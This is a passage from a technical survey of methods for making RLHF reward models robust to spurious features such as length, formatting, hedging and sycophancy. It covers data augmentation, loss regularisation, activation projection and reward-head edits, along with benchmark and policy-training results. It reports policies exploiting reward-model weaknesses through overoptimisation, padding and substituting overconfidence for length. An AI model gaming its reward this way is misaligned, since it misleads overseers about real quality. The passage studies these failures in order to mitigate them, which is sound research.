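RRM changes the data and leaves the loss almost alone. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues borrow the chosen and rejected responses from two other prompts picked at random. With the prompt's own two responses, that makes six responses and 15 possible pairs. One is the original comparison. In eight, one of the prompt's own responses meets a borrowed one, and the prompt's own response wins. The other six pair two borrowed responses, and the label is a tie. A reward model with a scalar score can learn from a tie through the loss

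L_tie = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest at d = 0.

Suppose annotators tended to choose responses with bold text. In the added pairs, a response written for the prompt beats one written for a different prompt, even if only the second uses bold, and two off-topic responses tie even if only one uses bold. Bold text therefore doesn't predict the labels in these pairs. The same holds for length, emojis or a stock opening phrase, and nobody has to list these features.

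Liu and colleagues argue from a causal diagram that the added pairs eliminate the influence of such features. The diagram omits the possibility that a flexible network could learn to check relevance first and still score bold text higher whenever both responses are on topic, as they are in nearly every group a policy samples. Experiments are needed to tell whether this happens. RRM raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%, but this model read both responses together and predicted the winner, while most online runs use a scalar reward model.

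The team trained two policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), one using the ordinary reward model and one using RRM. RRM raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.46% to 52.49%. The gain is large, but DPO is not online RLHF, because it fits the policy to preference pairs without sampling new responses during training. The policy therefore cannot find new weaknesses in the reward model as it trains, so the result is weak evidence of how RRM would hold up under PPO or GRPO. RRM is also a baseline in the later discussion of editing the reward head.

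Random pairings mostly train the reward model to detect whether a response is relevant. CROME (Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) creates more targeted comparisons using causal rubrics, which list the attributes that should determine quality for a given prompt. A language model rewrites a response to make it better or worse on one attribute, such as factual accuracy, and the direction of the change determines the label. Pairs that differ only in incidental features are labeled as ties. The method works only if the rewrites don't also change incidental features. If making an answer less accurate also makes it shorter, for example, the new pair again trains the reward model to favor length. The evidence for CROME comes from benchmark accuracy and best-of-N selection, not from training a policy with online reinforcement learning.

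Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, also reward attention to the prompt, but through the loss. They train a decoder to reconstruct an embedding of the prompt from features of the response, and treat a large reconstruction error s as a sign that the response has lost touch with the request. The training loss becomes

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + k (s_chosen − s_rejected))

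To fit the same labels with this extra term present, the learned score has to include −k·s, so a response with a larger error scores lower. The decoder's error was lower for the original response than for a stylistic rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it distinguished chosen from rejected responses no better than chance. The error therefore adds information that the preference labels don't carry. RewardBench accuracy for a 9-billion-parameter model rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. Best-of-N selection produced shorter outputs with higher length-controlled win rates, but again no policy was trained.

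### Constraining the shared representation

A new reward head starts with random weights, and the first gradients that pass through it can distort features that the language model learned in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, limit this damage with a method they call GRM. They keep the original language-model head beside the reward head and train both on the same hidden states:

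L = (1 − α) L_preference + α L_text

L_text can be a DPO loss, but the simplest version, −log σ(c log π_LM(y_chosen | x)), worked best overall. Here π_LM is the distribution from the language-model head and c is a constant. Minimising this loss raises the probability of the chosen response. Hidden states that must still support text generation are less able to specialise in quirks of the preference data.

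The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The Unified-Feedback test set comes from the same distribution as the training data, and the other two test sets come from other sources.

| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
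| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The advantage is greatest on unfamiliar data and with few training pairs. Freezing the pretrained features completely performed worse than standard training on all three test sets, so the reward model needs to adapt them.

Yang and colleagues then trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO for one epoch, using proxy reward models fitted to 20,000 comparisons and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to judge the results. With the baseline reward models, the gold score began to fall early while the proxy score rose, whereas with GRM both scores rose together. When a quarter of the training labels were flipped, GRM's gold score still passed 1.0 without a significant decline. This is direct evidence that changing reward-model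 training can delay overoptimisation in a policy, though only at small scale and with a reward model as the judge. The results don't show which features the policy stopped exploiting, because GRM doesn't target specific features.

Hong and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, constrain the scores instead. Their batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation penalises the squared sum of all the scores in a training batch, chosen and rejected together. If the two scores in a pair add up to t, and t has mean μ and variance v across pairs, the expected penalty on n random pairs is proportional to

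n²μ² + nv

The penalty discourages an overall offset in the rewards and differences in reward level between pairs, but it does not penalise the gap within a pair. Offsets cancel in the policy update, so any benefit must come through the penalty's effect on what the network learns. Hong and colleagues attribute overoptimisation to hidden states whose norms vary too widely, and the penalty limits the extreme scores that accompany this variation. They trained policies with RLOO and reported shorter responses with a higher win rate, although the penalty does not include a length term.

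CausalRM divides the representation itself. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, map the last hidden state h to two smaller vectors: z_c, intended for whatever causes the preference, and z_n, for everything else. The reward head reads only z_c. The loss is

L = L_preference + λ₁ KL_c + λ₂ KL_n + λ₃ ‖h − ĥ‖² − λ₄ L_adv

The KL terms limit how much information each vector carries. The reconstruction ĥ, computed from both vectors, prevents the network from discarding information. L_adv is the loss of an adversarial head trained to predict the preference label from z_n. Gradient reversal trains the rest of the network to maximise this loss, which strips z_n of anything that predicts the label.

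The terms alone don't identify length as irrelevant. If length predicts the labels, the adversarial term pushes it out of z_n, and the reconstruction term encourages the network to encode it in z_c, where the reward head can use it. Only the limit on z_c discourages this. According to the paper, recovering true causes from preference data alone remains an open problem in general, and its own guarantee requires extra assumptions about how the factors vary.

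The separation worked well on the biases the team tested. They added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses, then spread it evenly through the test pairs. A standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy, compared with 1.7 for CausalRM. On mathematics, CausalRM's average score varied less across response lengths (standard deviation 0.03) than that of an ODIN model trained specifically against length (0.12).

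For the policy test, PPO started from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and policies were scored by their share of correct final answers, which needs no judge. On five datasets outside the training distribution, the starting policy scored 80.0%, PPO with a standard reward model 83.1%, PPO with the strongest competing method 88.5%, and PPO with CausalRM 89.6%. Accuracy on preference pairs predicted these results poorly. InfoRM, an information-bottleneck method also covered in the section on penalties from internal signals, ranked pairs almost as accurately as the standard model (82.5% against 83.0%), but the policy trained with it fell to 49.9%, largely because it stopped writing final answers in the required format.

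In open-ended dialogue on familiar prompts, an AI judge preferred the CausalRM policy in 54.8% of comparisons and the standard policy in 12.1%, with ties in the rest. Two other judges also favoured the CausalRM policy. The team didn't count how often the trained policies used the planted prefix, or compare policies trained with CausalRM and ODIN. The policies improved, but it is still an inference that removing a particular bias caused the improvement.

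### Giving suspect labels less weight

Sometimes the labels themselves are wrong in a consistent direction. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep all the comparisons but trust some of them less. The Bradley–Terry model has an optional rationality parameter, which sets how reliably people choose the response with the higher reward. Papers usually write it β. With κ instead, to keep it apart from the KL coefficient, the loss on comparison i is

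L_i = −log σ(κ_i (r_chosen − r_rejected)), with κ_i = σ(k (θ − D_i))

D_i is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned. The constants θ and k set the threshold and the steepness.

The effect is easiest to see for one question with three biased labels and one correct label. Let Δ be the correct answer's score minus the biased answer's. At Δ = 0, the slope of the total loss is (3κ_biased − κ_correct)/2. The loss is convex in Δ, so the correct answer ends up ahead only if κ_correct is more than three times κ_biased, which is impossible if κ is the same for every label. With the settings that Horter and colleagues used for their larger dataset (k = 30, θ = 0.40), estimates of 0.3 and 0.5 give κ values of 0.95 and 0.05, so a difference of 0.2 in the judge's estimate is enough for the one correct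 label to outweigh the three biased ones.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model on simulated labels, then trained a policy with GRPO. The table gives the share of correct answers on 2,900 test questions. The untrained policy scored 42.4%.

| Correct to biased labels | Constant κ = 1 | Adjusted κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

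Other constant values of κ did no better on the 1-to-3 data, as expected from the slope. Lowering κ for every answer to a question that invites bias also failed on a second, much smaller dataset. This method treats people who avoided the bias the same as people who showed it, so the majority still prevails.

These are real policy results, but the task made transfer easy. Each response was a choice between A and B, and because GRPO normalises rewards within each group, the reward model only had to rank the two correctly. The biased labels did not come from human annotators, and the method has not been tested on free-form text. It also depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. Compared with constant κ, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 bias types that the judge recognised in more than 85% of pairs, but by at most one point for the four where the judge was close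 to guessing.

### How the corrections fail

A feature that looks irrelevant may carry information. A longer answer is appropriate when the prompt asks for a detailed explanation, and a reward model with no sensitivity to length may miss what makes that answer better. Lu and colleagues found a clearer case in safety data. A refusal contains little of the harmful request's content, so their decoder treated it as off topic and rated a dangerous but direct answer as more faithful to the prompt. They turn off the extra term when the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a set threshold. RRM has a related problem, because a generic refusal borrowed from one harmful prompt may be a good response to another.

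A list of irrelevant features is never complete. ODIN removes the effect of length on the reward but not the effects of headings, flattery and confident tone, so a policy that no longer gains from length can learn to use whichever of these still raises its score. Methods that don't need a list avoid this problem in principle, but the developer has to find out afterwards which features they removed. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) makes a theoretical proposal to locate the parts of a reward model that process rare cases and use them to guide data augmentation and regularisation, which might reveal gaps earlier.

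A correction can also be too strong or push in the wrong direction. On mathematics, the baseline reward models in the CausalRM study penalised long answers, so a developer who assumed the usual bias and subtracted points for length would have made the problem worse. ODIN's use of an absolute value handles bias in either direction. CausalRM lost accuracy when its adversarial weight rose from 0.05 to 0.2, because the constraint began to suppress the preference signal. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs can hide an overcorrection if most of the preferred responses share the feature. The next section gives measurements of overcorrected length bias.

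### When retraining is worth the cost

The extra loss terms require few additional resources if a developer already plans to train a reward model. In the mathematics experiments, CausalRM took 6.5 hours to train on eight GPUs, compared with 6.2 hours for a standard reward model and 26.1 for the PPO run that followed. GRM needs no additional data or models, and its gains were largest when there were few comparisons, as is usual for a team collecting its own. Adjusting κ requires a judge's verdict on every pair, but it addresses a fault in the labels that later changes to the score cannot identify without the same information.

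Training a new reward model is harder to justify when a good public one already exists. Replacing it means obtaining preference data of similar quality, repeating the evaluation in every domain, and retuning the KL coefficient, since the new scores will have a different spread. If code can measure the bias in the text, a penalty takes only a few lines. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, used a public 8-billion-parameter reward model with a linear length penalty for its released model. Chen and colleagues compared such a penalty with ODIN under matched settings for PPO and ReMax. The penalty improved the trade-off between quality and length, and ODIN improved it further.

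If length is the only irrelevant feature, a penalty is a reasonable first attempt. Retraining the reward model makes sense if the policy still pads its answers or if many later runs will use the same reward model. Retraining is easier to justify when the problem comes from the labels or from features that are hard to measure from the text. A developer who has the reward model's weights but not its preference data can still edit the trained network.

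## Removing a known bias from a trained reward model's activations

A reward model that responds to length has to represent length somewhere in its hidden states. If a developer can find that representation, they can remove it each time the model scores a response, without retraining. They need to know which bias to look for, and a few hundred examples are often enough to find it. Most of the evidence comes from tests of reward models, with very little from policies trained with them.

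### From contrasting pairs to a corrected score

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this edit mechanistic reward shaping. The method starts with pairs of responses that differ in the unwanted feature and in as little else as possible. To make pairs that differ in length, the researchers took school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset and had a language model write a correct solution to each. The same model then rewrote each solution at two to three times the length, without changing the answer.

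The reward model reads both versions, and the developer records the last hidden state of each, just before the reward head. If m₊ is the average state for the verbose solutions and m₋ the average for the concise ones, the probe is the difference between them, scaled to length one:

p = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

For any new response, the dot product p · h measures how far its hidden state h extends in this direction. Null-space projection subtracts that component, multiplied by a strength α:

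h′ = h − α (p · h) p

The reward head then scores h′ instead of h. At α = 1, h′ has no component along p, so that direction can no longer affect the score. To remove several biases together, Fein and colleagues first make the bias directions perpendicular to one another and then subtract the component along each.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers. The verbose solutions average (5, 5) and the concise ones (2, 1), so the difference is (3, 4) and p = (0.6, 0.8). The reward head has w = (2, 1) and b = 0. A concise, correct response has the state (3, 1) and scores 7, while a verbose, wrong one has the state (4, 3) and scores 11. Their components along p are 2.6 and 4.8. Subtracting these at different strengths gives:

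| α | Concise, correct | Verbose, wrong | Lead of the correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 11.0 | −4.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 6.2 | −1.8 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| 1.5 | −0.8 | −3.4 | +2.6 |

The head's sensitivity to the direction is w · p, which is 2 here, and the edit multiplies it by 1 − α. At α = 1.5 the sensitivity becomes −1, so the reward model penalises what it used to reward.

When the reward head is linear, the edited score is

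r′ = w · h′ + b = [w − α (w · p) p] · h + b

This is the score that the original hidden state would get from a head with different weights. A developer can therefore store the corrected vector in the head and run the model on an ordinary scoring server, without a hook. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits the head directly, with a fixed limit on lost accuracy, and belongs with the methods in the next section. Because the new score is still a linear function of h, the edit cannot remove a feature's influence in some contexts and keep it in others unless h represents the two cases differently.

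### Length bias in both directions

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from the recent Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older 2023 model built on DeBERTa. For each GSM8K question, they checked whether the reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, once with a concise correct solution and once with a verbose one. The concise solutions averaged 171 words, the verbose ones 477, and the incorrect ones 184. A reward model unaffected by length would be equally accurate in both comparisons. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the correct solution scored higher.

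| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa shows the familiar bias toward longer solutions. It picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was much longer, but it could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. After the edit, its accuracy fell to 46.6%, because removing the bias does not give the model the mathematical ability it lacks.

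The four newer models are instead biased against long answers. Their developers curated the training data to avoid a preference for length, and the models now lose 7.5 to 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution is verbose. The edit recovered most of that loss for three of them but had no statistically significant effect on Skywork-Llama-8B. A length penalty would make this error worse, as with the mathematics reward models in the CausalRM study.

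The probe was derived only from mathematics data, so Fein and colleagues also applied it to RewardBench 2. DeBERTa's rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The newer models' correlations were already positive, and the edit raised them slightly. AllenAI's, for example, rose from 0.369 to 0.441. The team thinks the edit raised these correlations by removing a penalty on long responses. The GSM8K results make that plausible, but a correlation across different prompts cannot confirm it, because longer responses in the benchmark may also be better.

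### Hedging, stated confidence and answer position

For hedging, each contrasting pair consisted of the same answer with and without an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure". Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After the edit, the change in each model's accuracy was between a loss of 1.8 points and a gain of 3.6 points.

The edited models still distinguished between hedged and direct answers. On MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, Skywork-Qwen-8B originally scored the direct version above the hedged one almost every time, whether or not it could identify the correct answer. After the edit, it scored the direct version higher in 69.6% of the cases where it could identify the answer and in 49.7% of those where it could not. The hidden state therefore contained some information about the model's own reliability,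 which the preference for direct wording had masked.

An experiment on the calibration of stated confidence shows how much the strength α matters. Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They correlated that label with whether the model had identified the answer as correct. A well-calibrated model would give high confidence the best score on questions it can answer. They built a direction for each confidence level and removed all three.

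| Reward model | Unedited | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

At α = 1 the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B more than doubled, and at α = 1.5 it collapsed. The collapse is not surprising, because subtracting more than the whole component reverses its sign, as in the numerical example. The two Llama-based models started out better calibrated, and full removal destroyed part of what made them well calibrated. The best α therefore depends on the model, and a developer needs questions with known answers to find it.

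The reward models also scored correct answers differently depending on their position in the list of options. On multiple-choice GSM8K questions, DeBERTa's accuracy varied across positions A to D with a standard deviation of 27.7 points, which the edit cut to 4.3. Skywork-Llama-8B's standard deviation was 7.6 points before the edit and 7.7 after, so a linear edit that reduces a bias in one reward model may not reduce it in another.

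### Benchmark accuracy and the scale of the scores

Fein and colleagues found that removing the length direction lowered mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and that removing several biases together lowered it to the same figure. The losses were smaller than 5 points by a statistical test, but that is a loose standard because the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard are within about 5 points of each other. AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points when the length direction was removed, while the two larger Skywork models lost none.

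Removing a bias direction can also shrink the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses while barely changing accuracy, which matters for training. Removing the hedging direction cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's average gap from 10.7 to 7.6. In another Skywork model, it cut the gap from 20.2 to 5.2, although accuracy moved by only 0.1 points. Unless the trainer normalises rewards, as GRPO does, a policy trained with this edited model would stay closer to its starting point and might look less biased for that reason alone.

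### Choosing among 64 responses

Fein and colleagues tested the edited reward model with best-of-64 selection but did not train a policy against it. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 responses to each prompt, and the original and edited reward models each selected one. This puts less optimization pressure on the reward model than training does, as a later section explains.

On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the team built new length probes from the two longest and two shortest responses to each of 293 prompts, and tested them on 512 other prompts. These pairs are less tightly controlled than the rewritten solutions, because a model's longest and shortest responses can also differ in quality. The average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. After a statistical adjustment for length, an AI judge preferred the edited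 model's choices in 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four of the five reward models. The edit made selection worse for AllenAI's model, whose edited version was preferred in 46.2% of comparisons.

Correlations between reward and length can mislead when pooled across prompts, as with ODIN's loss. An earlier correction estimates how reward rises with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. It reduced the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the correlation within prompts was 0.116, slightly higher than with no correction.

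On 807 held-out GSM8K questions, the probe reduced the within-question correlation from 0.076 to 0.007, and mean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points. Length had little influence on which of the 64 responses these four scored highest, so removing that influence could not help much.

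### Why sycophancy resists a linear edit

Sycophancy here means a reward model scoring an answer higher because the user suggested it. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and kept only the questions that the reward model answered correctly without the suggestion. Ideally, the model would favour the suggested answer only when it is correct, and always then. The table shows how often each model favoured the suggested answer.

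| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The probe was built by comparing responses that agreed with the user's suggestion with responses that disagreed. Removing it reduced harmful agreement, but also helpful agreement, in which the user supplies a correct answer that the reward model would have missed. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of harmful agreement fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, and its rate of helpful agreement fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. On the multiple-choice GSM8K questions, AllenAI's model got worse on both measures, with harmful agreement rising from 75.6% to 88.7% and helpful agreement falling from 96.3% to 27.6%.

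Agreement with the user is useful evidence when the user is right, but the projection removes it whether or not the user is right. A more selective edit would need a direction that separates agreement with wrong claims from agreement with correct ones. Fein and colleagues looked for one by training a linear classifier on the hidden states. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models, so in most of them the last hidden state hardly distinguishes the two kinds of agreement. The AUC for separating verbose from concise responses ranged from 0.84 to 1.00.

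They then removed the classifier's direction from the activations and trained a new classifier to see whether the same information remained in other directions. For length in AllenAI's model, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so a single direction had carried almost all of the information. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the AUC was still 0.770, so this smaller model represents length in more than one direction, and a single projection does not remove all of it.

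On this basis, Fein and colleagues divide biases into two groups. Length, hedging and position are low-complexity biases, for which removing a direction or a small set of directions works well enough to use. Sycophancy and sensitivity to a particular language model's style are high-complexity biases, which are hard to remove this way. The grouping reflects how well the edit worked, and the team does not claim that low-complexity biases are strictly linear.

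The case for putting style in the second group is weaker. The reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to responses to which one language model assigned unusually high probability compared with a panel of others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37 for one combination of models. But after the team removed one direction, the AUC for style fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, about as low as for length. The argument that style resists correction depends more on its close connection with content, which varies from prompt to prompt, than on this test.

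### SteerRM and sparse-autoencoder features

A direction computed from average differences can mix the unwanted feature with others that happen to accompany it. SteerRM tries to separate them first with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. In the form described by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, the encoder and decoder compute

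z = TopK(W_enc (h − c))

ĥ = W_dec z + c

where c is a learned offset and TopK keeps only the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of z is how strongly that feature is active. Because so few features are active at once, many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as the double asterisks that mark bold text.

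Zhang and colleagues trained a new reward model whose score is a weighted sum of such features, so a developer can change the weight of one feature directly. Sun and colleagues avoid that training by applying published autoencoders to existing reward models. Their procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 answers in Markdown, each with a copy that has the same words but no formatting.
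2. For every feature, the developer compares its average activation on the two versions. SteerRM selects the ten features with the largest and most consistent increase under Markdown.
3. During scoring, a forward hook encodes each token's hidden state, sets the selected features to zero, decodes the result and passes it to the next layer.

Most of the strongest candidate features were in layers 1 to 3 of 32-layer Llama-based models. Sun and colleagues searched only the first ten layers, because the autoencoders came from the base language model and reconstructed the reward model's later layers badly. Even in the early layers, replacing a hidden state with its reconstruction changed the score by about 0.65 to 1.14 points with no features removed. The edit adds 10% to 15% overhead to scoring.

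RM-Bench, the benchmark used to test SteerRM, pairs a correct response with an incorrect one and varies the formatting. The correct response has richer formatting than the incorrect one in easy pairs, matching formatting in normal pairs, and plainer formatting in hard pairs, so a reward model that favours presentation gets the hard pairs wrong. Across six Llama-based reward models, SteerRM raised accuracy on hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points and lowered it by 5.1 on easy pairs and 1.0 on normal ones. Accuracy on easy pairs fell mostly because SteerRM removed a shortcut that happened to give the right answer.

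The gap between easy and hard accuracy, a rough measure of the remaining bias, fell from about 42 points to 30, so most of the preference for formatting remained. In GRPO, a policy whose responses to a prompt differ mainly in formatting would still be pushed towards more formatting at full strength.

The table shows two of the six models under different edits, in per cent.

| Reward model | Edit | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
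|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | None | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 70.3 |
| Skywork | SteerRM | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 | 71.5 |
| Skywork | Subtract the mean difference | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 | 52.1 |
| Tulu | None | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 66.5 |
| Tulu | SteerRM | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 | 68.1 |
| Tulu | SteerRM with Skywork's features | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 60.0 |
| Tulu | Subtract the mean difference | 53.9 | 48.6 | 44.4 | 49.0 |

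Sun and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They averaged the difference between Markdown and plain hidden states at each layer and subtracted that vector from every response's hidden states. Average accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5% across the six models. Skywork's results reversed, with 20.8% on easy pairs and 81.5% on hard ones, so the edited model strongly favoured plain text. Sun and colleagues conclude that the mean difference mixes formatting with quality and that sparse features are necessary.

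The experiment does not fully support the second conclusion, because it subtracted the same vector from every response, including those with no formatting to remove. At the last hidden state, a constant subtraction would shift all scores equally without changing any comparison. In earlier layers, it can push plain responses into states that the later layers were not trained on. Fein and colleagues subtract only as much of the direction as each response contains, at the last layer, and lost little accuracy. Neither team compared projection with sparse features on the same bias.

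Reusing one model's features in another saves the work of finding them again, but it can lower accuracy. Skywork's ten features raised hard-pair accuracy in all five of the other models but lowered average accuracy in four. In Tulu, easy-pair accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, below its accuracy on hard pairs, so the edit had overcorrected. The models share an architecture and represent formatting in similar places, but their reward heads depend on it to different degrees. Using 100 example pairs instead of 500 reduced Skywork's hard-pair gain from 9.2 points to 1.4.

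### Evidence from trained policies

Fein and colleagues say they did not examine what policies learn from these biases during RLHF, and SteerRM's main experiments did not involve training a policy. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) trained policies after a related edit, but with DPO instead of online reinforcement learning. They found the neurons whose activations correlated most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words copied from the prompt. They then fixed those neurons at their median values while using the reward model to choose the best and worst of five responses for the training data.

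Editing the reward model had little effect on the biases themselves. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy, DPO with an unedited 2-billion-parameter reward model raised average response length from 1,323 to 1,538. With 1.7% of the reward model's neurons fixed, length rose to 1,511, so the edit prevented about an eighth of the growth. With a second reward model, in which the method fixed only 0.085% of the neurons, length did not change. A plain length penalty cut the average from 1,538 to 1,194, below the policy's length before training, but the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval also dropped from 57.2% to 50.0%.

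Quality often improved anyway. With the edited 2-billion-parameter reward model, a Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, while its AlpacaEval responses became slightly longer. In this case, the edit made the preference labels more useful without making the policy more concise.

An edit can also reduce the bias it targets but push the policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, subtracting a length penalty from the reward model's score. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five in the earlier study. Responses became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift. In the earlier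 study, this reward model's accuracy had fallen by 27.1 points when correct answers were hedged, which suggests why confidence was available as a substitute.

This experiment changed the score rather than the activations, but Lamparth and colleagues argue that projections carry the same risk. A correction fitted to one set of responses can remove the reward's linear dependence on a feature across that set. Training then moves the policy towards other responses, where the dependence may return and other biases may have more influence. A test on the original set would not detect either problem. Removing the length and hedging directions together would prevent the specific substitution that Lamparth and colleagues observed, but it would also shrink the gaps between scores and leave sycophancy in the reward for the policy to exploit.

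## Editing the reward head and training a policy on the result

If the reward head is linear, the projection that Fein and colleagues apply to the last hidden state gives the same scores as a single edit to the head's weight vector w. *BiasReducer* makes that edit directly. It also trains policies on the edited reward model with GRPO, while the activation edits have not been tested this way.

### What a head edit costs

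The head of RM-Mistral-7B, a public reward model, has 4,096 weights at the end of a network of about 7 billion parameters. Because the rest of the network stays fixed, a developer can run it once over a set of responses and save the hidden states. Testing each candidate head then takes one dot product per response and no gradient steps.

The edit becomes part of the saved model, so scoring takes no longer than before. By contrast, the forward hooks that Sun and colleagues use must run on every response. A developer who keeps a copy of the old vector can undo the edit.

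Editing the reward head works with any policy optimiser, because PPO, GRPO and best-of-N all receive only the score. The optimiser can still weaken the edit's effect, as GRPO does when it scales a partly removed bias back up.

### Deriving the edit

Let z be a number computed from the hidden state that is high when a response has some attribute, such as length. The covariance between the hidden state and z is a vector with one entry for each entry of h:

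C = Cov(h, z) = E[(h − E[h]) (z − E[z])]

The score is linear in h, so its covariance with the attribute is a dot product:

Cov(r, z) = Cov(w · h + b, z) = w · C

To make this zero with the smallest possible change to w, subtract the part of w that lies along C. A strength λ generalises the edit:

w′ = w − λ [(w · C) / (C · C)] C

Like α in the activation edit, λ multiplies the score's dependence on the concept by 1 − λ, so their covariance is zero at λ = 1 and changes sign above it. The idea comes from *LEACE* (2023), which derives the smallest change to a set of hidden states that removes their covariance with a concept. *BiasReducer* changes the reward head instead and skips LEACE's step of rescaling the hidden states by their own covariance.

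Suppose the hidden state has two entries and the source data contains four responses. The two short responses have z = −1, and their states are (1, 0) for the wrong one and (3, 2) for the correct one. The two long responses have z = +1, and their states are (3, 4) for the wrong one and (5, 6) for the correct one. Then C = (1, 2). With w = (3, 1) and b = 0, both w · C and C · C equal 5, so the edit subtracts λ(1, 2) from w.

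| λ | Edited w | Short, wrong | Short, correct | Long, wrong | Long, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 3 | 11 | 13 | 21 |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.25 | (1.75, −1.5) | 1.75 | 2.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | (1.5, −2) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −4.5 |

The original head scores a long, wrong response above a short, correct one. At λ = 1, length has no effect on the score, but the reward for being correct also drops from 8 points to 2, because the hidden-state directions for correctness and length partly overlap. At λ = 1.5, the head penalises correct answers.

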